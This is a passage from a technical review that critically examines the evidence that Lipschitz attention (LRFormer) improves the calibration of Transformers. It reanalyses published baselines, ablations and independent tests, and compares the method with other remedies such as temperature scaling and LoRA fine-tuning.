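Other methods did better than LRFormer in two comparisons. The ensemble had a slightly lower ECE on CIFAR-10. After training on CIFAR-100, SNGP was better at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 ones, and the ensemble also did better than LRFormer on this task, by 0.003.

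Several of LRFormer's leads over SNGP are too small to be strong evidence that it is better. On CIFAR-10, its AUPR is higher by 0.003 and 0.006, but all these scores have error margins of 0.01. On CIFAR-100, its ECE is 0.007 lower than SNGP's, which has a margin of 0.012. The AUPR scores against SVHN are also less impressive than they look. SVHN has 26,032 test images and each CIFAR set has 10,000, so random guessing scores about 0.72 if SVHN is the positive class, compared with 0.50 in the harder test.

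LRFormer made 32% fewer mistakes than SNGP on CIFAR-10, and its NLL was 28% lower. On CIFAR-100 it made 26% fewer mistakes and its NLL was 36% lower. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so the lower NLL may partly reflect LRFormer's higher accuracy and is weak evidence that it was less overconfident.

### Where the baselines came from

Ye and colleagues copied every competing method's results in the main tables from earlier papers. Most came from the 2020 tests of SNGP, which used a Wide ResNet with 36.5 million parameters. LRFormer therefore differs from its competitors in architecture, size, image resolution and training recipe, as well as in attention. The tables do not include an ordinary Transformer trained in the same way, which would have removed most of these differences.

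Some of the copied figures also don't come from the papers that introduced the methods. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced DUQ in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). Their version reached 93.2% on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, ResNet-18. The 94.7% in the LRFormer table matches the result for the version that Liu and colleagues trained for their SNGP tests.

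The workshop paper adds AUROC scores and combines results from different sources in its ensemble row. The AUROC scores for SNGP, DUQ and the ensemble match those in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), in which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues introduced DUE and used an ensemble of five networks. The other figures in the ensemble row match the ten-network ensemble from the SNGP tests, but Ye and colleagues label the whole row as an ensemble of five.

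One copied figure, the ordinary network's AUPR of 0.781 against SVHN, looks like an outlier. The same network with spectral normalisation has 0.974, but the two had almost the same AUROC in the 2022 rerun by Liu and colleagues. A reader who compares LRFormer with the 0.781 will greatly overestimate its advantage.

Such figures also changed considerably in the 2022 rerun, even though the same group tested the same methods on the same type of network. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of the ensemble rose from 0.021 to 0.041, and that of the Gaussian process layer without spectral normalisation fell from 0.064 to 0.034. Both changes are several times larger than LRFormer's lead over SNGP. The change in the ensemble's ECE favours LRFormer, which would have beaten the newer ensemble on this measure by a wide margin.

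The choice of uncertainty score also affects AUROC. The workshop paper reports an AUROC of 0.983 for LRFormer on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and lists SNGP at 0.940. In 2022, Liu and colleagues measured 0.960 for SNGP when they used the top probability as the score. With the Dempster–Shafer score, which treats an input as uncertain when its logits are small, they measured 0.984, which is as good as LRFormer's result.

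In the harder test, LRFormer trained on CIFAR-100 reached an AUROC of 0.799 in the workshop paper. In 2022, an ordinary Wide ResNet reached 0.795 and SNGP reached 0.798. LRFormer was barely better at detecting similar but unfamiliar images, although it was about five percentage points more accurate on familiar ones.

### Two accounts of the training

The workshop and conference papers report identical results for the main model, down to the error margins, but they describe its training differently.

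| | Workshop paper | Conference paper and supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretrained on ImageNet-1K, except for the attention layers | Main text rules out pretrained models "from the extra datasets"; supplement lists settings for ImageNet-1K pretraining |
| Output layer | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, described as optional |
| Training runs | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, ECE, NLL | 97.2%, 0.012, 0.100 | 97.2%, 0.012, 0.100 |
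| CIFAR-100 accuracy, ECE, NLL | 85.2%, 0.018, 0.538 | 85.2%, 0.018, 0.538 |

The conference paper's main text also mentions pretraining with a learning rate of 0.006, followed by fine-tuning on CIFAR at 0.004. The supplement reverses these two rates. "Extra datasets" may mean only datasets other than ImageNet-1K, which would reconcile the two accounts of the starting weights. That reading would not explain why the averages over five runs and over ten runs are identical to the last digit.

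If the main model did start from ImageNet weights, it was trained on about 1.3 million additional photographs, while the Wide ResNets were trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR training images. That would make its accuracy easier to explain. Ye and colleagues note that Transformers do worse than convolutional networks when trained from scratch on small datasets, and their six-layer model without pretraining reached only 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.0% on CIFAR-100. The six-layer model also differs in depth and optimiser, so this comparison is inconclusive.

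The main tables therefore support the conclusion that a Transformer with LRSA can be accurate and well calibrated on CIFAR, but they do not show that LRSA is the reason.

### Changing only the attention

The most relevant test compares four attention layers in the same Transformer on CIFAR-100. The last column of the table adds an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, calculated from the formulas derived earlier, assuming a single head, 196 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1. The bounds for L2 attention and LRSA also assume tied query and key weights.

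| Attention | ECE | NLL | Upper bound on the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 0.066 | 0.580 | none |
| L2 | 0.048 | 0.582 | 189 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.626 | 1.9 million |
| LRSA | 0.018 | 0.538 | 63,000 |

All three Lipschitz designs had a lower ECE than dot-product attention, and LRSA cut it by almost three quarters. Ye and colleagues compared the models at an accuracy of about 85%, so differences in accuracy cannot explain much of the drop in ECE. This is the paper's best evidence that changing the attention layer can improve calibration.

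Only LRSA improved both ECE and NLL. L2 attention lowered ECE without improving NLL, and cosine attention more than halved ECE but made NLL worse. At equal accuracy, this means that the cosine model's average confidence was closer to its accuracy within each bin, but its probabilities were worse in some other respect. Its confidence may have separated correct from incorrect answers less well, or it may have given very low probabilities to the true class on some images.

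The comparison has no error margins. Its LRSA figures match those in the main results table, where the margin on ECE is 0.005, so the 0.048 gap in ECE between LRSA and dot-product attention is probably more than noise. The 0.010 gap between LRSA and cosine attention is less certain.

How Ye and colleagues chose the figures adds to the uncertainty. For each model, they report the best test ECE and NLL reached during training while its accuracy was within one percentage point of 85%. Picking the best of several test scores favours a model whose ECE fluctuates more. It can also favour a model that reaches 85% early, since confidence often keeps rising late in training, as it did in the ResNet that Guo and colleagues studied. It would be fairer to choose the stopping point using separate validation images.

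Ye and colleagues also treat a lower ECE as less overconfidence, although ECE counts underconfidence too. They do not report average confidence, which would have shown whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

ECE did not follow the Lipschitz bounds either. Cosine attention had a lower ECE than L2 attention even though its bound is about 10,000 times higher. Its bound is so high because Ye and colleagues used a smoothing constant of $10^{-8}$, which allows a slope of 10,000 near zero. LRSA had the lowest ECE, and its bound at the $\alpha$ of 500 that they used for CIFAR-100 is more than 300 times that of L2 attention. The true constants could be in a different order, because upper bounds can be very loose and the trained weights need not have norm 1. But if bounded sensitivity improved calibration, we would expect ECE to fall as sensitivity fell, and there is no sign of that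 in this test.

### The six-layer comparison

Ye and colleagues also trained smaller Transformers with six layers from scratch, using the same backbone for each method, and tested them against SVHN.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary Transformer | 85.9% | 0.697 ± 0.01 | 0.755 ± 0.05 | 0.852 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | With DUE | 85.6% | 0.534 ± 0.02 | 0.835 ± 0.04 | 0.892 ± 0.01 |
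| CIFAR-10 | With SNGP | 85.4% | 0.493 ± 0.01 | 0.828 ± 0.03 | 0.896 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | LRFormer | 85.3% | 0.445 ± 0.01 | 0.850 ± 0.05 | 0.908 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary Transformer | 63.0% | 1.786 ± 0.01 | 0.783 ± 0.02 | 0.870 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | With SNGP | 63.0% | 1.541 ± 0.01 | 0.813 ± 0.01 | 0.893 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | LRFormer | 64.0% | 1.404 ± 0.02 | 0.842 ± 0.01 | 0.917 ± 0.01 |

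DUE is missing from the CIFAR-100 rows because its training did not converge. The conference paper states that LRFormer was more accurate than the ordinary Transformer on CIFAR-10, but its table shows the reverse. LRFormer was more accurate on CIFAR-100, and neither difference exceeds the error margins.

The ordinary Transformer's NLL on CIFAR-10 was 0.697, which is high for its accuracy. A model with the same accuracy that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.859 and divided the rest evenly among the other nine classes would have an NLL of about 0.72. That is only slightly worse, even though such a model's confidence would not distinguish hard images from easy ones. The Transformer's probabilities were therefore poor, most likely because it assigned too much confidence to its wrong predictions. LRFormer had a much lower NLL at nearly the same accuracy. The test did not include ECE or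 a check of whether temperature scaling would have corrected the ordinary Transformer's probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, LRFormer's AUROC is 0.095 higher than the ordinary Transformer's. If the reported margins are standard deviations over ten runs, this lead is about four standard errors, while its lead over SNGP, about 0.022, is just over one. Its lead over DUE is even smaller. On CIFAR-100 the lead over SNGP is clearer, at 0.029 with margins of 0.01. The margins are uncertain, however, because the paper's pretraining test repeats LRFormer's CIFAR-10 AUROC of 0.850 with a margin of 0.01 instead of 0.05.

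In the workshop version of this test, the models labelled SNGP and DUE had only the Gaussian process output layers of those methods. If the same is true of the six-layer models, the "SNGP" Transformer had no spectral normalisation, so its results don't show how well the full method works on a Transformer. If LRFormer also had a Gaussian process output layer, as the workshop model did, comparing the ordinary Transformer with the SNGP version roughly isolates the effect of adding that layer, and comparing the SNGP version with LRFormer roughly isolates the effect of changing the attention.

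If the six-layer LRFormer used a Gaussian process output layer, that layer accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in NLL and three quarters of the improvement in AUROC on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it accounts for about two thirds of the NLL improvement and half of the AUROC improvement. The attention layer still improves the results, most clearly in NLL, where the gaps of 0.049 and 0.137 are well outside the margins. If the six-layer LRFormer had an ordinary output layer, the result would be more favourable to LRSA, because LRSA alone would have beaten the Gaussian process layer.

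### The sweep over alpha

A natural test of the theory would be to tighten the constraint gradually and measure confidence at each step. Ye and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the multiplier on LRSA's scores, in the six-layer model on CIFAR-100, but reported only accuracy and NLL.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.4% | 1.706 |
| 100 | 66.0% | 1.371 |
| 500 | 64.0% | 1.404 |
| 1,000 | 62.1% | 1.426 |

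If the queries are equally long and the query matrix has norm 1, the earlier calculation shows that no token can receive more than 1.33 times the weight of another at $\alpha = 1$. Attention is then close to a plain average, which fits the low accuracy at that setting. Under the same assumptions, scores can fall to −29 at $\alpha = 100$ and −143 at $\alpha = 500$. Either is enough for a head to put almost all its weight on a few tokens, so the divisor hardly limits how sharply the tested models can focus.

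Accuracy and NLL were both best at $\alpha = 100$, yet the comparisons used 500 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues recommend the highest $\alpha$ that preserves predictive performance. They also say that a large $\alpha$ makes the model less Lipschitz, so their rule selects the loosest constraint that still works, which is strange for a method meant to limit sensitivity.

The sweep shows that LRSA needs a fairly large $\alpha$ to be accurate. It cannot show whether a smaller $\alpha$ makes the model less overconfident, because NLL rose whenever accuracy fell. Reporting ECE and average confidence at each setting would have helped answer that question.

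### What pretraining contributed

Another test loaded ImageNet-1K weights from a standard Transformer into the six-layer LRFormer. The weights went only into the MLPs and position embeddings, which have the same form in both networks, and not into the attention layers.

| Trained on | Pretrained | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.3% | 0.445 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 86.2% | 0.419 | 0.913 |
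| CIFAR-100 | No | 64.0% | 1.404 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 66.8% | 1.212 | 0.869 |

Ye and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, since users can reuse existing weights. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised AUROC by about 0.06, nearly three times LRFormer's lead over the SNGP version in the six-layer comparison. On CIFAR-100, it lowered NLL by 0.19, compared with LRFormer's lead of 0.14. If the 12-layer model was pretrained and its competitors were not, pretraining could account for much of its advantage in the headline results. Pretraining's effect on accuracy here was too small to explain the gap between the six-layer and 12-layer models, so depth, the training recipe or pretrained weights in more of the network must also matter.

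### The two-moons picture

The visual evidence for distance awareness comes from two moons, a toy dataset with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. Ye and colleagues trained a small nine-layer Transformer and plotted its uncertainty across the plane. The plot they describe as near ideal shows low uncertainty on the crescents and high uncertainty elsewhere. The plots for a deep ensemble and DUE show uncertainty mainly near the boundary between the classes, and the plot for SNGP is in between.

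The DUE model in this comparison lacked the restrictions on its hidden layers that define the method, which partly explains why LRFormer looks better than DUE in the 2023 picture. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had tested DUE with and without these restrictions on the same toy data in 2021. With residual connections and spectral normalisation, DUE was uncertain away from the crescents, much like LRFormer. With a plain feed-forward network instead, it was confident far from the data. SNGP also did better in its developers' own tests than in this comparison.

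Earlier experiments with DUQ suggest that an upper Lipschitz bound alone would not produce such a picture. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that DUQ without a gradient penalty was confident far from the crescents, and that penalizing only gradients that were too large did not help. The picture became nearly ideal when they also penalized gradients that were too small, which forces the model to respond to changes in its input. LRSA provides at most an upper bound, so LRFormer's good result on two moons is probably due in part to its residual connections or, if it had one, its Gaussian process output.

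It is hard to conclude much from toy data. Deep ensembles, for example, do badly on two moons but are among the strongest methods on real images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suggest that they do badly on two moons because the problem is so simple that the separately trained networks all learn nearly the same boundary.

### The missing experiment

A first step towards isolating LRSA's effect would be to train four versions of the same Transformer, each with either dot-product attention or LRSA and either an ordinary or a Gaussian process output layer. All four would need the same starting weights, training recipe and stopping rule. The published tests may already cover three of these combinations, but it is unclear which output layer LRFormer had, and the tests report ECE and AUROC on different models.

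Such a test would show what LRSA contributes, but not whether the Lipschitz property is responsible. Replacing dot-product attention with LRSA also changes the form of the score, adds an input-dependent divisor, and apparently ties the query and key weights, any of which could affect confidence. The DUE experiments also varied more than the constraint. There, a related model reached an AUROC of 0.958 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with constrained hidden layers and 0.876 without them, but the constrained version was a Wide ResNet and the other was VGG-19, an older design without residual connections.

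A more specific test would include dot-product attention with tied weights, which is not Lipschitz, and L2 attention with both tied and separate weights, which can be Lipschitz only when the weights are tied. If tying the weights improved calibration equally in both kinds of attention, the Lipschitz property would be unlikely to explain the improvement. Researchers would also have to measure the local Lipschitz constants of the trained networks on test images and on unfamiliar ones, as Castin and colleagues did for language models. If the theory is right, the less sensitive networks should be less overconfident at equal accuracy. Ye and colleagues measured neither the sensitivity of their networks nor the direction of their calibration errors, so they did not test this prediction.

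## Independent tests on Transformers

Very few researchers outside the original groups have tested Lipschitz attention for calibration. Only one published comparison appears to include LRFormer, and it covers a single set of skin images. Outside researchers have tested SNGP on Transformers more often, and it did badly in several of those tests.

### LRFormer and L2 attention on skin lesions

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Halbheer, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2024) is about building ensembles of Transformers efficiently. Its 2026 revision tests LRFormer and L2 attention as baselines on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes.

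Their standard network is a 12-layer vision Transformer with about 87 million parameters, initialized with weights trained on ImageNet-1K. The table also includes two 16-member ensembles. One averages separately trained networks. The other, a snapshot ensemble, trains a single network with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, saves a copy at the end of each cycle and averages the copies. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated score of a model that ignores the image and assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the dataset.

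| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.138 | 0.291 |
| LRFormer | 74.3% | 0.053 ± 0.022 | 0.737 | 0.354 |
| L2 attention | 74.1% | 0.065 ± 0.024 | 0.766 | 0.360 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 84.9% | 0.058 | 0.431 | 0.217 |
| Sixteen separate networks | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.536 | 0.218 |
| Class shares only | 66.9% | 0 | 1.13 | 0.52 |

LRFormer had 62% lower ECE and 35% lower NLL than the standard network, but it made 62% more mistakes and its Brier score, here summed over the classes, was 22% higher. L2 attention showed the same pattern.

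NLL and the Brier score rank the two networks differently because the standard network was close to certain even when it was wrong. If it had put a probability of 1 on every prediction, its Brier score would have been 0.318, not far above the 0.291 it got. NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the network's NLL of 1.138 is no better than a model could get by ignoring the image. LRFormer had a lower NLL because it avoided the most extreme penalties, but it made more mistakes, and their number matters more in the Brier score.

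A crude correction to the standard network would have beaten LRFormer on all four measures. Setting the network's confidence in its predicted class to 0.841 on every image, and dividing the rest equally among the other six classes, would keep the accuracy at 84.1% and give an ECE of zero, an NLL of 0.72 and a Brier score of 0.29. Temperature scaling would probably do better, since it would still leave confidence lower on doubtful images than on clear ones. On CIFAR-100, dividing the logits of the same type of network by 2 reduced its ECE from about 0.145 to 0.029 without changing any prediction.

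The snapshot ensemble had about the same ECE as LRFormer, and its accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher, so better calibration on these images did not require giving up accuracy.

The comparison gives no evidence that LRFormer's rescaled score improves on plain L2 attention. Their ECEs differ by 0.012, which is less than one standard error if the margins are standard deviations over five runs, as they are elsewhere in the paper. But in Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, LRSA had less than half the ECE of L2 attention. Because the margins are wide, a single training run of one of these models could also give an ECE well above or below the average.

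### Possible reasons for the lost accuracy

Ordinary moles make up 6,705 of the images in HAM10000, so always answering "mole" would be right about 67% of the time if the test images have the same mix. LRFormer's accuracy was only about 7 percentage points higher than that, compared with 17 for the standard network.

Halbheer and colleagues do not say how they initialised or trained the two Lipschitz models, so lost pretraining could explain much of the drop. The ImageNet weights come from a network with dot-product attention and separate query and key matrices. L2 attention and LRFormer compute attention scores differently and tie those matrices, so the pretrained attention weights would not work the same way in them. If the models started from random weights, they had to learn visual features from scratch from about ten thousand photographs.

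Two other observations fit this explanation. LRFormer and L2 attention ended within 0.2 points of each other, which suggests a shared cause. L2 attention also has not lowered accuracy this much elsewhere. In Ye and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, it and dot-product attention both had an accuracy of about 85%. A lack of capacity is a less likely cause, because an ordinary pretrained Transformer with only 5 million parameters and smaller patches reached 89.0% on the skin images.

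A poor choice of $\alpha$, the multiplier on LRFormer's scores, could also lower accuracy by about ten points, as it did in the sweep by Ye and colleagues. But L2 attention has no such multiplier, and its accuracy fell just as much on HAM10000.

Tying the query and key matrices is a stronger candidate, since both models do it. Other research treats attention as the prediction of a Gaussian process, which requires a symmetric similarity between tokens and therefore tied matrices. *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (Bui, Tran Huu et al., 2025) reports that tying significantly reduces performance, and proposes a version that keeps the matrices separate. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang et al., 2026) also extends its method to separate matrices for this reason. The attention layers in both papers differ from L2 attention in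 other ways, so L2 attention may not lose the same amount of performance.

The training loss may have made things worse. For HAM10000, Halbheer and colleagues gave mistakes on rare classes more weight, using a formula based on the number of images $n$ in each class:

$$w \propto \frac{1 - \beta}{1 - \beta^{n}}, \qquad \beta = 0.9991.$$

With the class sizes of the full dataset, the rarest class, a benign growth called dermatofibroma with 115 images, gets about ten times the weight of moles. This weighted loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each class is proportional to its true probability times its weight. If 90% of identical-looking lesions were moles and 10% were dermatofibromas, the model would ideally predict 47% mole and 53% dermatofibroma under this loss, and so give the less likely diagnosis. This effect would reduce the accuracy of a network that fits the training images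 poorly, but not of one that fits them all perfectly, because that network treats no training image as ambiguous.

The two Lipschitz models might also have had lower ECE because they fit the training data poorly, whatever their Lipschitz constants were. Training mainly inflates confidence in networks that get nearly all their training examples right. To distinguish the effect of poor fit from that of the Lipschitz constraint, LRFormer would need to be compared with a dot-product Transformer that has the same starting weights and training settings, and preferably with a second one that has tied matrices.

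### SNGP on a vision Transformer

Halbheer and colleagues also tried SNGP, which combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer, on the same type of Transformer. They started from ImageNet weights and trained the network on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs. They applied spectral normalisation to the attention layers and the MLPs, with a limit of 0.95 on each matrix. Accuracy levelled off at around 42% on the training images and reached only 32.2% on the test images, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary network. The test NLL was 2.7.

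Their explanation is that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant, which breaks SNGP's assumptions. This is a good reason to expect no guarantee of distance awareness, but it does not explain why the network failed to fit its training images, because the ordinary Transformer uses the same kind of attention and learned the task well.

Spectral normalisation may have damaged the pretrained network. Suppose the query and key matrices of a pretrained head each have a spectral norm of 10. Reducing both norms to 0.95 multiplies every score by about 0.009, ignoring bias terms. Before normalisation, a score gap of 5 gives one token 148 times the weight of another. Afterwards, the gap is 0.045 and the ratio is 1.05, so the head roughly averages its inputs. An MLP also contains two matrices, so its contribution to the residual connection would shrink in a similar way. This fits the finding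 that normalising only the MLPs gave similar results. Further training could not restore the old weights because the limit still applied.

The Gaussian process layer is a less likely culprit. Its variance cannot change which class the network predicts. The random features also look reasonable on paper. The layer takes a normalised vector of 768 entries, whose length is about 27.7, and multiplies it by random weights with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two vectors at right angles then have a covariance of

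$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(0.05 \times 39.2)^2\Big) \approx 0.15$$

relative to that of a vector with itself, so the layer can tell unrelated images apart.

Ye and colleagues' results with six-layer Transformers support this reading. The version that probably had only the Gaussian process layer was about as accurate as the ordinary one. But Halbheer and colleagues did not report a run with the Gaussian process layer alone, so their result does not show which part failed.

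### SNGP on language models

Halbheer and colleagues cite two earlier studies on language tasks as signs of the same problem. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2022) tested SNGP on ELECTRA, a language model similar to BERT, and found its performance highly unstable. One task, CoNLL-2003, was to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They started with only the model's most confident predictions, gradually included more of the rest, and measured the errors at each step. On this measure, where lower is better, SNGP scored 56.43 and the ordinary model 6.08.

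Ulmer and colleagues (2022) ran a similar task on Danish text. SNGP labelled 22% of the words correctly, compared with 93% for an LSTM, an older type of network without attention. Most words in ordinary text are not part of a name, so a model that always answered "not a name" would do far better than 22%. The low score suggests that training failed, so it is little evidence of how well SNGP estimates uncertainty when it does train. They also found training quite unstable when they started from a pretrained BERT. The documentation of the NLP Uncertainty Zoo, a software library on Ulmer's website, includes a warning about the same instability.

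These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who introduced SNGP and found that it outperformed the other single models in their BERT experiments. Halbheer and colleagues overlook the BERT experiments when they write that SNGP's developers validated it only on convolutional networks.

The strength of the normalisation is one possible reason for the conflict. Liu and colleagues tune the limit to the data, and limits of 3 or more are common on convolutional networks. The vision Transformer test varied which layers had the limit but reported only one value, 0.95. Raising the limit from 0.95 to 3 allows a branch with two matrices to be about ten times as strong.

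The tasks also differ. Liu and colleagues used BERT to classify whole sentences by user intent, whereas both name-finding tasks need a label for every word. A fair replication would run SNGP on one pretrained Transformer, vary the limit and the set of normalised layers, and test each of SNGP's two parts alone.

### How often other researchers use these baselines

Lipschitz methods have not become standard baselines for Transformer calibration. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with six others on two image datasets and two text datasets. The six include temperature scaling, two kinds of Gaussian process attention and an approximation that treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, but not LRFormer, L2 attention or SNGP. Mahfoozi and colleagues do include SNGP among their Transformer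 baselines.

Researchers outside the group that developed LRFormer have tested it on only one medical dataset, with undisclosed training settings and no matching dot-product model for comparison. There appears to be no independent test of its calibration on text or of its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. This is too little evidence to confirm or refute the results of Ye and colleagues.

### A direct test on convolutional networks

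The most direct evidence on how a Lipschitz bound affects confidence comes from convolutional networks. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different upper bounds $L$ on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They cite LRFormer but do not test a Transformer. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they also report the direction of the calibration error, which lets readers calculate each network's average confidence.

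| Upper bound $L$ | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 40.1% | 0.230 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 64.7% | 0.135 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 82.3% | 0.032 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 88.2% | 0.016 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 94.1% | 0.055 |
| None | 93.0% | 97.7% | 0.047 |

Tightening the bound lowered confidence at every step, as the theory predicts. Calibration improved only down to a bound of about 32, below which the networks became underconfident. The network with $L = 1$ was the least sensitive and by far the worst calibrated. The unconstrained network has a somewhat different design, so the last row is not exactly comparable with the others.

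The bound acts partly like a temperature, because dividing the logits by $T$ also divides the bound by $T$. But training under a bound also changes what the network learns. The best correction for the trained $L = 1$ network was to multiply its logits by about 1.85. This raised its bound to about 1.85, far below the bound of about 32 that worked best in training. Chiron and colleagues suggest that the two values differ because the $L = 1$ network is much less accurate, so it should not be very confident.

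Their method, LiST, searches for the right bound automatically. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on a held-out tenth of the images, and then updates the bound:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \frac{L_{\text{old}}}{T}.$$

The bound tightens when the network is overconfident ($T$ above 1) and loosens when it is underconfident ($T$ below 1). Starting from bounds between 0.01 and 10, the search ended at nearly the same value each time, with a spread of less than 3%. On CIFAR-10 that value was about 34.7, and the resulting network reached 86.6% accuracy with an ECE of 0.008.

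The best Lipschitz bound varies with the dataset and the amount of training data. It fell from 34.7 with 50,000 training images to 5.2 with 1,000, and on the full CIFAR-100 it was 25.0. A designer therefore cannot choose a small bound in advance and expect well-calibrated confidence. The bound needs to be tuned on held-out data, as the temperature is in temperature scaling.

Focal loss, which gives less weight in training to examples the network already classifies well, gave an ECE of 0.017 at an accuracy of 93.1%. LiST had a slightly lower ECE but was 6.5 points less accurate, which is a large loss if calibration is the only goal. The constraint also made the network more resistant to attack. When an attacker could change each image by a distance of up to 0.5, the LiST network still classified 43.3% of images correctly, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary network.

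The sweep suggests another explanation for the HAM10000 results, where the Lipschitz models were also less accurate and less overconfident than the standard network. If their constraints were tight, the constraints could have caused both changes, rather than the loss of pretraining. However, LRFormer and L2 attention bound only the attention layers, while Chiron and colleagues bounded the whole network. Choosing between the two explanations would require measuring how sensitive the trained skin-lesion models were to changes in their input.

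## Other explanations and remedies for overconfident Transformers

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, yet some Transformers that use it are overconfident, some are well calibrated, and some are underconfident. The missing constant therefore cannot by itself determine a model's calibration. It might still contribute, because training can affect how sensitive attention is to changes in the inputs it receives. But the evidence is clearer for training and fine-tuning as causes, and several remedies reduce overconfidence without making attention Lipschitz.

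### Calibration without Lipschitz attention

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Vision Transformers with ordinary attention were among the best calibrated, both on ImageNet and on corrupted versions of its images. MLP-Mixer, which uses MLPs instead of attention to mix information between patches, was also among the best. Contrary to what the Lipschitz argument would suggest, the vision Transformers were better calibrated at equal accuracy than BiT, a family of ResNets whose layers are all Lipschitz.

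Pretraining did not fully explain the calibration gap between model families. When Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million and 300 million images, the larger set improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. They conclude that architecture matters, but comparing whole families cannot identify which part of the architecture is responsible.

Newer models are often underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six classifiers on ImageNet and found the three newest underconfident. BEiT and EVA are Transformers, while ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision Transformer. The researchers did not isolate the cause, but their candidates include pretraining, data augmentation and regularisation. Some regularisation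 lowers confidence by design. Label smoothing, for example, trains a network to give the true class a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1.

Dao and colleagues report a more extreme case. Their largest vision Transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, was right 97.9% of the time but had an ECE of 0.180. At that accuracy, overconfidence can add at most 0.021 to ECE, so at least 0.159 must come from underconfidence.

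Hekler and colleagues got a different result with medical images. They fine-tuned two Transformers and two convolutional networks on ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal images, and the convolutional networks were better calibrated on all four datasets. This fits the Lipschitz argument, but the convolutional networks were also more accurate, and the researchers suggest that these networks' focus on local patterns suits medical images. The study did not measure sensitivity, so its result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

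### Fine-tuning changes calibration

A more controlled comparison keeps the form of attention fixed and changes only the fine-tuning. Halbheer and colleagues adapted a pretrained vision Transformer to CIFAR-100 in two ways. Full fine-tuning updated all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) froze the pretrained weights $W_0$ and learned a small correction to each attention matrix:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

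With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the 768-by-768 matrix they correct. Correcting the query, key, value and output matrices in all 12 layers takes about 590,000 numbers, less than 1% of the network's parameters.

The fully fine-tuned network had an accuracy of 76.6% and an ECE of 0.145, while the LoRA network had 79.6% and 0.014. Both networks use dot-product attention, so its lack of a global Lipschitz constant cannot explain the difference. On the skin-lesion images, LoRA lowered ECE less, from 0.139 to 0.085, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.2%.

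Sensitivity could still play a part, since LoRA may leave the network less sensitive on real images. Measuring both networks' local Lipschitz constants would test this. Another possible explanation is that full fine-tuning has more freedom to fit every training example and then keep increasing the logits.

Calibration can also change when the attention weights stay the same. Prompt tuning adapts a model by learning a few input vectors instead of updating its pretrained weights. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, is well calibrated before prompt tuning. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that after tuning, CLIP is underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on new ones. *M-PFT* (2026) reports the same pattern in a similar model, SigLIP.

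The evidence on language models is less direct. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of post-training, consistently worsens calibration. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) examines the confidence that vision-language models state in their answers. Most of the models were overconfident, though those trained to reason about images were better calibrated than instruction-tuned ones. The comparison is between different models rather than the same model before and after post-training. A model's stated confidence can also differ from its softmax probabilities, which a Lipschitz bound would limit.

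### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number $T$, fitted to minimise NLL on held-out data. This also divides their Lipschitz constant by $T$. For an overconfident network, $T$ is above 1, so scaling makes the logits less sensitive to the input without changing attention. It adds almost no computation.

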